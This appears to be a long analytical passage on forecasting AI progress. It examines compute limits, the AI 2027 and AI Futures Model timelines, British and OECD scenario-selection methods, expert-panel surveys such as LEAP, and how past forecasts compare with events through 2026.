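A physical limit would make a better upper bound than a modeller's judgment. Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, looked for one in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) by estimating the largest single training run that each constraint would permit by 2030. For comparison, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

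| Constraint | Supply assumed by 2030 | Largest training run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million, in units of Nvidia's H100 | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³¹ |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of text, images or other data) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
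| Delays in moving data between chips | Not a matter of supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030, with power as the tightest constraint. *Scaling Intelligence* (Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, 2025) later estimated that the largest training runs would need 4 to 16 gigawatts in 2030. Most of that range is above the earlier study's estimate of what a single site could supply.

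These limits are uncertain, mostly because supply depends on what companies choose to build. The range for chips spans a factor of 500, and the range for data spans a factor of more than 3,000. The lower ends also assume that industry keeps expanding. If a blockade of Taiwan closed the factories that make most advanced chips, the number of chips could fall well below 20 million.

More importantly, a limit on computing power doesn't by itself limit capability. If better methods triple what developers get from each operation every year, the gain over seven years is about 2,200-fold. A run with 10,000 times GPT-4's computing power would then match a run that used GPT-4's methods and about 22 million times its computing power. To put an upper bound on capability, a forecaster who accepts every figure in the table would also have to bound the improvement in methods, which is what AI researchers,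 human or artificial, are trying to increase.

### AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

Models of AI-assisted research estimate that improvement. In the basic loop, computing power and researchers produce better training methods, these methods produce better AI systems, and those systems do part of the research, which speeds up the next round. The loop's speed depends on how much each round adds and how much harder new ideas become to find.

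*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the most influential forecast of this kind. It is a detailed story, with two alternative endings, in which AI automates programming and then reaches superintelligence within 2027. Many readers took the title as the date the authors expected. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later.

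The most likely year and the median year can differ a lot when a distribution has a long upper tail. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and 10% to 2030, and spreads the remaining 43% over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. A scenario has to be set in some year, and the most likely one is a reasonable choice. But policymakers who plan only for that scenario will have no plan for the other years, which together have an 80% chance.

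The AI Futures Project replaced the calculations behind its *AI 2027* scenario with the *AI Futures Model* (2025). The new model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one, largely because it assumed AI would speed up research less before that point. The model's first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

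METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and proposes an alternative with 8. The AI Futures Model's developers set its ranges themselves, using measurements, surveys and other researchers' opinions, and revise them often. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his median estimate for the current doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, at 80% success, from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

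Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to estimate when that milestone will arrive. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses the speed-up that AI gives to software engineers. In its simplest form it has three inputs, for which Kokotajlo's medians were:

- a present speed-up of 2 times
- a doubling time of 5 months for the speed-up minus one
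- a speed-up of 20 times for an Automated Coder.

The speed-up minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so counting from August 2026 puts the milestone in May 2028. Based on a METR study, Kokotajlo thought the present speed-up could be as low as 1.04. Starting from that value would take 8.9 doublings and delay the milestone to spring 2030.

Each author then weighted the three methods and adjusted the result by judgment. Their forecasts for the Automated Coder in August 2026 were:

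| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three people who use the same model and share most of their evidence disagree by 40 years about the upper end of the range. They are fairly close at the lower end, which can't be earlier than the present. Averaging their medians would hide almost all of the disagreement.

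The forecasts behind these dates all explicitly assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they give no weight to a treaty, pause or law that slows the leading companies. This is a legitimate way to estimate what technology permits. But a reader who wants to know what will happen also has to account for the probability of a deliberate slowdown, which would move every date in the table later.

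### The dispute over the growth curve

The most criticized parameter determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is harder or easier to achieve than the last. Growth is exponential if every doubling takes the same effort, and superexponential if each takes less than the one before, in which case the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

The 12-hour example shows the effect. The AI Futures Model applies the parameter to effective computing power, which is computing power adjusted for better methods, but applying it to time shows the same effect more simply. In this example, the first doubling takes seven months.

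| Each further doubling takes | Time horizon in December 2030 |
|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | About 970 hours (six working months) |
| The same time | About 3,700 hours (nearly two working years) |
| 10% less than the last | About 1.3 million hours (some 650 working years) |

In the last row, infinitely many doublings take a total of 7 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 70 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by the end of 2031. If the first doubling takes four months instead, the total is 40 months and the date moves to June 2029. On this curve, a higher or lower measurement of the horizon of present-day AI would change neither date.

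In the note on its simpler model, METR criticises the AI Futures Model for its sensitivity to the growth parameter, which alone could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Forum readers raised a similar objection to the original *AI 2027* calculations. One of the modellers agreed that the possibility and importance of superexponential growth should have been more prominent, but denied hiding it.

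A trend that ends in human-level AI has to grow faster than any exponential at some point, because an AI that can do every task a person can do, however long, has no finite time horizon. This is a serious argument for a superexponential curve, but it doesn't establish when the curve should start to bend away from an exponential, or whether the bend is already visible.

By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues had accepted much of the criticism. They wrote that relying on the time horizon had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows which horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people strongly disagree about the curve. They therefore looked at revenue and at the speed-up in coding, where they think the shape of the curve matters less. All the methods gave similar dates, but this is only somewhat reassuring because the same people chose the inputs for each.

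### How the dates have moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote the *AI Futures Model*, have moved their forecasts both later and earlier. The model pushed Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder back to late 2029 and Lifland's to early 2032. In April 2026 they moved these dates earlier, to mid-2028 and mid-2030, and in August they moved them again, to November 2027 and January 2030.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and they later revised the figure to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's year of rapid acceleration would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, not accounting for slower growth in computing power and staff.

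The largest revision came in November, just after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November below 4%. Assuming no deliberate slowdown, all the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning an AI good enough that a company would rather have automated researchers alone than the best human research team without AI.

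The revision depends heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Naam's figures from OpenAI and Google are also evidence against the revision, although Anthropic may be ahead of both companies.

The revision also shows how the unlikely tail of a forecast can be useful. One method kept the August model and its parameter ranges but discarded every simulated future that didn't match the new estimate of acceleration. The remaining futures had a median date of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, while simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The method thus based a new forecast on futures that had made up less than 4% of Kokotajlo's August distribution. If he had trimmed that distribution to its central 90%, most or all of those futures would have been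 missing, and the model would have been of little use for forecasting under the new estimate.

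## How do governments choose a few AI scenarios out of many?

A government department that tests its plans against written scenarios has time for about five, whereas a computer model can run thousands of simulated futures and easily include unlikely ones. The department must therefore discard almost every possible future, and its rules for doing so matter at least as much as the scenarios it keeps. The British government and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, have both published AI scenarios for 2030 and explained how they chose them. In both cases, AI soon surpassed the slowest progress they had considered.

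### From 32 combinations to five

*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), by the Government Office for Science, contains the first British set of AI scenarios. The office, which advises ministers, produced it quickly in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts, to inform that November's AI Safety Summit. It published the report in April 2025.

The team began with 27 open questions about AI and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties", meaning factors that are important and hard to predict. For each, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030.

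| Uncertainty | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Gradual improvement, with AI that only responds to requests | Early human-level AI that acts alone, sets goals and improves itself |
| Ownership and access | Large technology companies control AI | Start-ups and open-source developers have it too |
| Safety | Safeguards keep pace with AI | Safeguards lag behind |
| Use | AI is part of many daily activities | Few AI products attract people |
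| Geopolitics | Countries share resources and align their rules | Countries withhold resources, with more conflict |

Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2^5, or 32, combinations. The team accepted that allowing only two outcomes was unrealistic, but needed to do so to reach a manageable number. It added the detail back when it wrote the stories.

The team narrowed down the 32 combinations using morphological analysis, which compares outcomes in pairs. The analyst asks whether each outcome could occur alongside each outcome of the other uncertainties, then drops every combination that contains an incompatible pair. The five uncertainties produce 40 pairs to check. Ruling out one pair removes eight combinations, because the other three uncertainties could still go either way. The technique saves far more work on larger problems, since the 15 million combinations in Kilian and colleagues'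 study contain fewer than 1,100 pairs.

The experts thought, for example, that high capability fitted best with controlled access, because large companies would probably have driven the progress and training such systems would probably take a lot of data and computing power. The team still kept at least one of the eight futures in which highly capable AI is open to everyone, whereas treating the experts' view as a veto would have removed them all. The Government Office for Science scores that scenario, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", 5 out of 5 for both capability and openness.

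That was a sensible decision, since a pair can be unlikely without being contradictory. But the team removed combinations for being either "implausible or incoherent", and its account of the method doesn't list the 19 it removed. A reader therefore can't tell which futures were contradictory and which merely seemed far-fetched in 2023. Only the far-fetched ones would need another look as AI changes. The standard for plausibility was also loose, since a scenario counted as plausible if the experts generally felt it could happen.

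The experts then voted on the remaining 13 scenarios to help find five that were diverse and informative. These criteria suit a set of test cases, but they have little to do with likelihood. A scenario can be chosen over a much more probable one that is too similar to another in the set.

### What changed in 2026

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, replaced the original set. It has six uncertainties because the team separated AI's effect on jobs from how widely people use AI. The team scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5, which allows 15,625 (5^6) combinations. It rewrote all five scenarios and tested them in workshops and peer review, but it describes the pruning and the vote only for the original set. Four of the five new scenarios have a clear predecessor, so the choices made in 2023 still shape the range.

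| 2023 scenario | Capability | Closest 2026 scenario | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | Slow Burn | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | Open Frontier | 1 |
| None | – | Augmented Growth | 3 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | Transformation Economy | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, with themes from Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | Take-Off | 5 |

The 2026 edition uses scores of 1 and 5 to mark the ends of what the team considers plausible by 2030, given where AI stands now, and warns that they are "not absolute minima or maxima". A 1 for capability still means AI that is substantially better than today's, and a 5 for security still allows some malicious use.

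The scores therefore can't be compared across the two editions. In 2023, the lowest capability level meant a "call and response" system, which answers a request and waits for the next one. In 2026, the lowest level means AI that writes nearly all code, outperforms experts in cybersecurity, and completes software tasks that would take an experienced person days. Groups of AI agents plan, delegate and check one another's work. The team renamed the "AI Disappoints" scenario "Slow Burn" because it no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint conclusively, even if the highest capabilities take longer to arrive.

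The old lower end of the range was meant to be an extreme but plausible outcome for 2030, but it was out of date by 2026, when, by the Government Office for Science's own account, AI systems were already operating "with high autonomy". The team was right to raise the lower end, but may have raised it too far. In both of the new low-capability scenarios, progress slows only after 2028. No scenario has progress stopping in 2026 or 2027, although a war over Taiwan or a collapse in investment could happen in either year.

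The upper end has moved less. The 2023 edition already had self-improving AI at the top of its capability scale, but it classed superintelligence as a "wildcard", meaning possible but not likely by 2030. It kept wildcards out of the scenarios and suggested using them as shocks to test plans against. The 2026 scenario "Take-Off" comes close to that wildcard. In it, automated research sets off rapid self-improvement, and from 2029 AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

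### The OECD's four trajectories

In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD paper, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) based their scenarios on the speed of AI progress rather than on combinations of uncertainties. They reviewed the literature, interviewed nine experts and extrapolated trends, using evidence up to October 2025. Their four scenarios range from progress halting to progress accelerating. For each one, they give the arguments for and against it, a historical parallel, and the 50% time horizon AI would have in mid-2030. The parallel for a halt is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off.

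| Trajectory | Assumption about task length | Software tasks in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Stops at double the 2025 level | 4 hours |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days |
| Progress Continues | Doublings keep their recent pace | 24 days |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling is 10% faster than the last | More than a month |

The days in these scenarios seem to be 24 hours long, because two hours, doubled every seven months from autumn 2025, grows to between 500 and 600 hours by mid-2030. In eight-hour working days, "Progress Slows" would mean about 6 days and "Progress Continues" about 72.

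Hobbs and colleagues kept all four trajectories because the evidence was "insufficient to discount" any of them. This is the permissive version of the evidence standard. The experts' expectations for 2030 matched the two middle trajectories, "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues", so keeping only what they expected would have excluded the two extremes.

The same test can't explain why there are only four trajectories, since many other paths would also pass it. Hobbs and colleagues don't claim that their set is exhaustive. They mention another path that rises quickly until 2027 and then flattens, and they add eight variants in which some abilities are stronger or weaker than the rest. These variants include superintelligence and "Forgetful AI", which is creative but bad at retaining what it learns.

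The lowest trajectory was out of date for software almost immediately. The paper, published in February 2026, gave a lower limit of four hours for 2030. Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, already had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and even the low end of METR's interval was above four.

A plateau is still possible, but it would have to be at a higher level. The other trajectories also need to be raised. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives about 2,070 hours by mid-2030, between three and four times the figure for "Progress Continues". The software results provide little evidence about abilities such as handling objects in a cluttered room, where the OECD's lower limit may still be realistic.

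Official scenarios take months to write and review, so they will keep going out of date. A scenario that describes how progress changes over time, such as "progress stops within a year", would stay usable longer than one tied to a capability level measured before publication.

### Futures left out on purpose

Both British sets assume that the UK government introduces no new AI policy, so that officials can use the scenarios to find out what difference a new policy, such as a safety law, would make. But the Government Office for Science acknowledged in the first edition that it was "implausible to imagine the UK government does nothing" before 2030. Every scenario therefore includes an unrealistic assumption, even though the sets were selected for plausibility. The scenarios can show where policy is needed, but anyone who reads them as forecasts will probably overestimate the harm.

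The first edition also excluded largely benign futures, because most of the experts thought that reaching one would require government action. None of its scenarios scored above 3 for international cooperation. To give a more balanced picture, the 2026 edition added "Augmented Growth", which scores 5 for both cooperation and security. It still has no scenario in which AI is highly capable but few organisations use it, although the team says this could happen if laws, costs or public distrust limited adoption.

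The OECD paper describes what AI could do in 2030 but leaves out most of its effects on society. It covers little about who would control AI, how many jobs it would replace or how criminals would use it. Someone planning for misuse would have to add all of that, and the range of possible harm would be much wider than the range of capability.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, used a method similar to the British one but disclosed more of its exclusions. Its report *The future of AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each. CFG turned nine factors into yes-or-no questions, which gave 512 combinations, and discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it dropped as irrelevant the futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows. It didn't consider these futures unlikely, but thought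 that misuse mattered more for policy.

Disclosure also lets readers find mistakes. Unless there is an international agreement, CFG rules out a world in which one developer is at least a year ahead of all others while the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. These conditions conflict if the front-runner is American, but both can be true under CFG's definitions if it is Chinese, so the rule also excludes futures in which China has a clear lead. This was probably an accident, and readers could not have found it if CFG had published only the final scenarios.

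CFG's slowest scenario has dated too. The team finished it in April 2025 and had progress levelling off by late 2026.

The three groups shared some experts, so their agreement on a broad range from slow progress to take-off is weaker evidence than it looks. The Government Office for Science thanks Hamish Hobbs, lead author of the OECD paper, as one of the outside experts who helped with its 2026 scenarios, and CFG also lists him as a contributor.

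### Should the scenarios have probabilities?

None of these sets includes estimates of how likely its scenarios are, so readers may treat the scenarios as equally likely or judge an outcome's likelihood by how many scenarios include it. Three of the five scenarios in the first British set scored 4 or 5 for capability, compared with one in the second. Only the scale and the choice of scenarios changed, but someone who counted scenarios would conclude that very advanced AI had become less likely between 2023 and 2026.

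Assigning equal probabilities to scenarios that aren't equally likely can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose a ministry could spend £100 million on preparations that would save £700 million if AI progress accelerates and nothing otherwise. If officials give each of the OECD's four trajectories a 25% chance, the expected saving is £175 million and the preparations are worth funding. If the real chance of acceleration is 5%, the expected saving is £35 million, which is less than the preparations cost.

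Hobbs and colleagues don't give probabilities for their scenarios because they consider the uncertainty too great for accurate ones, and their experts had little confidence in their own predictions. The Government Office for Science put likelihoods outside the scope of its 2026 edition, and argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. CFG considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to take each future seriously on its own terms.

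The detailed stories are better left without probabilities. "Slow Burn" includes a market correction in 2028, populist campaigns against AI and a possibly shrinking American lead. Even if slow progress is likely, the chance of all that happening together is tiny, so a probability for the whole story would mislead people. The British scenarios also overlap, and the real future could move from one to another, so their probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 100%.

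These arguments against assigning probabilities are much weaker for the broad trajectories. People can give rough odds on whether AI progress will stall, slow, continue or accelerate by 2030. The first British edition already gives such a judgment in words, calling superintelligence by 2030 "not likely", and the OECD paper reports which trajectories its experts expected. A wide probability range, such as "between 5% and 30%, weak knowledge", would convey the same kind of judgment more clearly.

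A rough range of probabilities is often enough for a decision. The £100 million preparations are worth buying if the chance of acceleration is above one in seven (about 14%). Officials who are sure that the chance is above or below that figure need no further precision. If their range includes it, they know which disagreement to investigate. *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), from the German appliedAI Institute, comes closer to this approach. It weighs three projections of how fast AI will progress in an outlook that the institute keeps updating.

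Withholding probabilities also doesn't stop readers from assigning their own. When Britain's health department adapted the 2026 scenarios, it used only "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off", and took high capability as its baseline. It reasoned that the important question for health care was how the UK would deploy and govern advanced AI, not whether such AI would exist. That may be a reasonable bet, but it gives slow progress a probability of zero in the exercise, so the department could miss the problems a health service would face if it reorganised around AI that arrived late. If the scenarios had included even a rough probability for slow progress, the department would have had to explain why it ignored that possibility.

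## How do expert panels set their ranges, and how well have those held?

Unlike the British and OECD teams, expert panels make numerical forecasts. But someone has to write the questions first, and experts can only assign probabilities to outcomes that the questions allow for.

The best-documented panel on AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, has surveyed it about once a month since June 2025. The panel has 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in geopolitical forecasting, and to about 1,400 members of the public.

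### Three futures and no "none of these"

In the first survey, panellists read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. A capability counted if some system had it and could perform reliably at no more than the cost of a human professional, whether or not anyone used it.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | About half of those that take a person 8 hours | Almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
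| Research | Good literature reviews, but few original solutions | Rapid improvements to existing technology | Years of work done in days, weeks or months |
| Novels | Need heavy rewriting | Need normal editing | Good enough for a Pulitzer Prize |
| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with some help | Do so in any American home, as fast as most people | Also fix the plumbing, in any home in the world |

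The only options were "slow", "moderate" and "rapid". On average, the experts expected 28% of the panel to choose "slow" in 2030 and 23% to choose "rapid", which leaves 49% for "moderate".

Readers on an online forum objected that the slow option was much too fast to serve as a lower bound. It included household robots well beyond those of 2025, and no option described AI stagnating. The OECD's scenarios, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reprints, include one that does, called "Progress Stalls".

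One of the panel's authors replied that respondents choose the best-matching scenario, so "slow" also covers anything slower. The author added that the question wasn't designed to capture extreme possibilities, and that more scenarios would have made the survey more burdensome. The author also said some panellists thought the slow scenario had already come true.

This reply explains how someone who expects a stall should answer, but the result still can't serve as a lower bound. The 28% covers both a complete halt and a world with robots that load dishwashers, and nobody can separate the two. Calling that world "slow" may also have suggested to respondents that at least this much progress was normal. The institute would have had to test a second version of the question to find out whether it did.

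The slow option also combines abilities that progress at different speeds. Its software standard resembles a 50% time horizon of eight hours on METR's tasks, which Claude Opus 4.6 passed in February 2026, although those tasks are tidier than freelance work. The slow option was therefore probably too low a floor for software, even though it was too high for robots.

### A predicted vote is not a probability

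The institute asked what percentage of panellists would choose "rapid" in December 2030. The average answer was 23%, which the institute first reported, incorrectly, as the chance of rapid progress. An expert who is sure that opinion in 2030 will be divided, with 23% choosing "rapid", could reasonably answer 23%. So could an expert who sees a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone chooses it and a 77% chance that nobody does, but only this second expert is giving the probability of an event. The institute corrected its wording after critics pointed this out. Some respondents had probably misread the question in the same way, so it's hard to know what the average means.

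The institute had good reason to ask about votes, because anyone can count them and score the forecasts against them, even if people in 2030 disagree about which scenario came true. But this also makes a forecast about AI partly a forecast about other experts' opinions.

The panel's dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) assume that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, the median date is 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labour.

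The overall chance of AGI is about 40% by 2050 (half of 80%) and 60% by 2065 (three quarters of 80%), so it passes 50% between those years rather than by 2050. These figures are approximate because the medians for the two questions can come from different people.

### How much the wording matters

The 2023 survey behind the 2047 median for human-level machines shows how much a question's wording can change the forecast date. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. They gave a 10% chance that, if science continued undisrupted, unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. When they were asked about automating every occupation, the median was 2116 instead of 2047.

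The two forecasts are 69 years apart, even though the events sound almost the same, since an occupation consists of tasks. Some of the gap may reflect real differences between the questions. The occupation question followed several others about particular jobs, and respondents may have thought about whether employers would adopt the machines as well as whether the machines could do the work.

Grace and colleagues asked some researchers in what year the chance of human-level machines would reach a given figure, such as 50%, and asked others what the chance would be by a given year. The second format tends to produce later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such wording differences shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same. The median forecast for human-level machines moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so a change in wording could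 have produced a shift of that size.

Wording can matter even more for tiny probabilities. In a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, people who answered in percentages gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction by 2100. People who answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. If a range excluded outcomes less likely than one in a million, extinction would stay in it based on the first group's median but not the second's.

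### Why experts' intervals are too narrow

People who state a range usually make it too narrow. Alpert and Raiffa (1982), in *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*, asked students for low and high values that they were 98% sure would enclose quantities such as American egg production. About 20 of 1,000 such ranges should have missed the true value, but 426 did.

Asking for more extreme values hardly helped. One group gave "astonishingly" low and high values, and the truth still fell outside them 38% of the time. Training worked better. Another group's misses fell from 34% to 19% after feedback and a long explanation of the problem, but they were aiming for 2%. Derbyshire and colleagues found that asking for "surprising" values widens people's ranges, but these results suggest the ranges could still be far too narrow.

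In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Henrion and Fischhoff found that physicists, despite their expertise and careful measurement, had also consistently understated their errors. They compared historical measurements of constants such as the speed of light with later, better values. In 1941, for example, the recommended speed of light was 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value is about 299,792, so the error was four times the stated uncertainty.

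Physicists can calculate the error from known sources, but not from an unnoticed flaw in their apparatus. AI forecasters face the same difficulty with training methods that nobody has invented yet. Forecasters also have a social reason to give narrow ranges. *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995) found that people often prefer a narrow estimate that misses the truth to a very wide one that contains it.

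For most quantities, LEAP asks experts only for their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and Murphy and colleagues fit a smooth curve through them. Values outside the middle half are determined by the shape of that curve, with little direct input from experts, and Murphy and colleagues warn that the results there may be less reliable. They also calculate that disagreement between experts accounts for 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other 49%. Using the median expert's interval as the panel's range therefore leaves out about half of the variation.

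### Forecasts that were too slow, and some that were too fast

The longest record for AI comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which the Forecasting Research Institute had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts make forecasts and try to change one another's minds. In 2025, the institute compared their forecasts with events in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. These are the probabilities that the two groups had given to what AI systems went on to achieve by mid-2025:

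| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam across 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four results are far from independent, because better language models improve all four at once. If they were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. With the strongest possible dependence, that chance could be as high as 2.3%. The record is good evidence that both groups underestimated the general trend, but much weaker evidence than four independent misses would be.

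Both groups overestimated progress in some areas, expecting cheaper hydrogen from renewable power and more removal of carbon dioxide from the air than the world had achieved by 2024. The institute also found no clear link between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term existential risk, so the experts' better forecasts on AI benchmarks are weak evidence for their higher estimates of catastrophic risk.

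Some forecasts have also overestimated the pace of AI progress. In Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey, the median researcher expected a machine to fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker within about six years. No robot could do this in 2022. In December 2024, Elon Musk called it "increasingly likely" that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025, but it did not. Events in 2025 moved at only 65% to 75% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario.

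A panel's errors also depend on whom the organisers invite. When Epoch AI reviewed forecasts of AI progress in 2025, it found that people who expected human-level machines before 2030 had also predicted faster gains on benchmarks. A panel with more of these people would probably have had a median forecast of faster progress.

An AI model nearly reached the median forecasts in LEAP's eighth survey before the survey had closed. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the longest time horizon that any AI would reach by the end of the year, this time at 80% success. The record at the start was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that this was already within the range of the median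 predictions, with more than seven months left. Within 18 days of the survey opening, the record had risen by more than four fifths of the increase that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

### A Millennium Prize Problem

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems, and a mathematician solved one of them before modern AI. In August and September 2025, 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve another or substantially help someone do so, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Their median estimates were 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

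It took about 14 months. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of computer code. The day after the announcement, two organisations behind the proof-checking software endorsed the proof.

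The median expert's forecast was too late, but the panel's full range included an early proof. A quarter of the experts had given at least a 50% chance by 2030, while another quarter had given 10% or less. Many of those with low forecasts argued that such problems require deep conceptual breakthroughs, and some thought AI would need an entirely new architecture. The proof is strong evidence against the need for a new architecture, since Claude is a language model.

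It is less clear how to score the forecasts. LEAP counts a problem as solved only after credible reports from the Clay Institute, and only if at least three of a panel of five mathematicians agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably indispensable. The institute's prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute won't accept a computer check alone and wants mathematicians to understand the proof.

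LEAP scores such questions with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. An expert who said 10% on the 2027 question will score 0.81 if it resolves to "yes", but 0.01, which looks almost perfect, if the prize rules push the resolution past 2027.

Some forecasters had noticed this. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he gave only 2% for 2027 because of the two-year rule, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. A reader who took the 2% as his judgment of AI's mathematical ability would have misunderstood him. Separate questions about when AI finds a proof and when the institute accepts it would have prevented this confusion.

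Metaculus (2024), a public forecasting site, asked a stricter question about when an AI operating independently would settle one of the problems and have the result published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, the median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge guided Claude's search, so this proof probably wouldn't count even after publication.

### Asking about a future that experts think is far off

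For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 specialists in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities, such as matching a team of top virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory work. The conditional estimate is useful even though the experts were wrong about when AI would reach those capabilities.

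Most experts expected AI to reach that score only after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, the biosecurity group behind the test, checked existing models and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the virologists in April 2025, within months of the survey.

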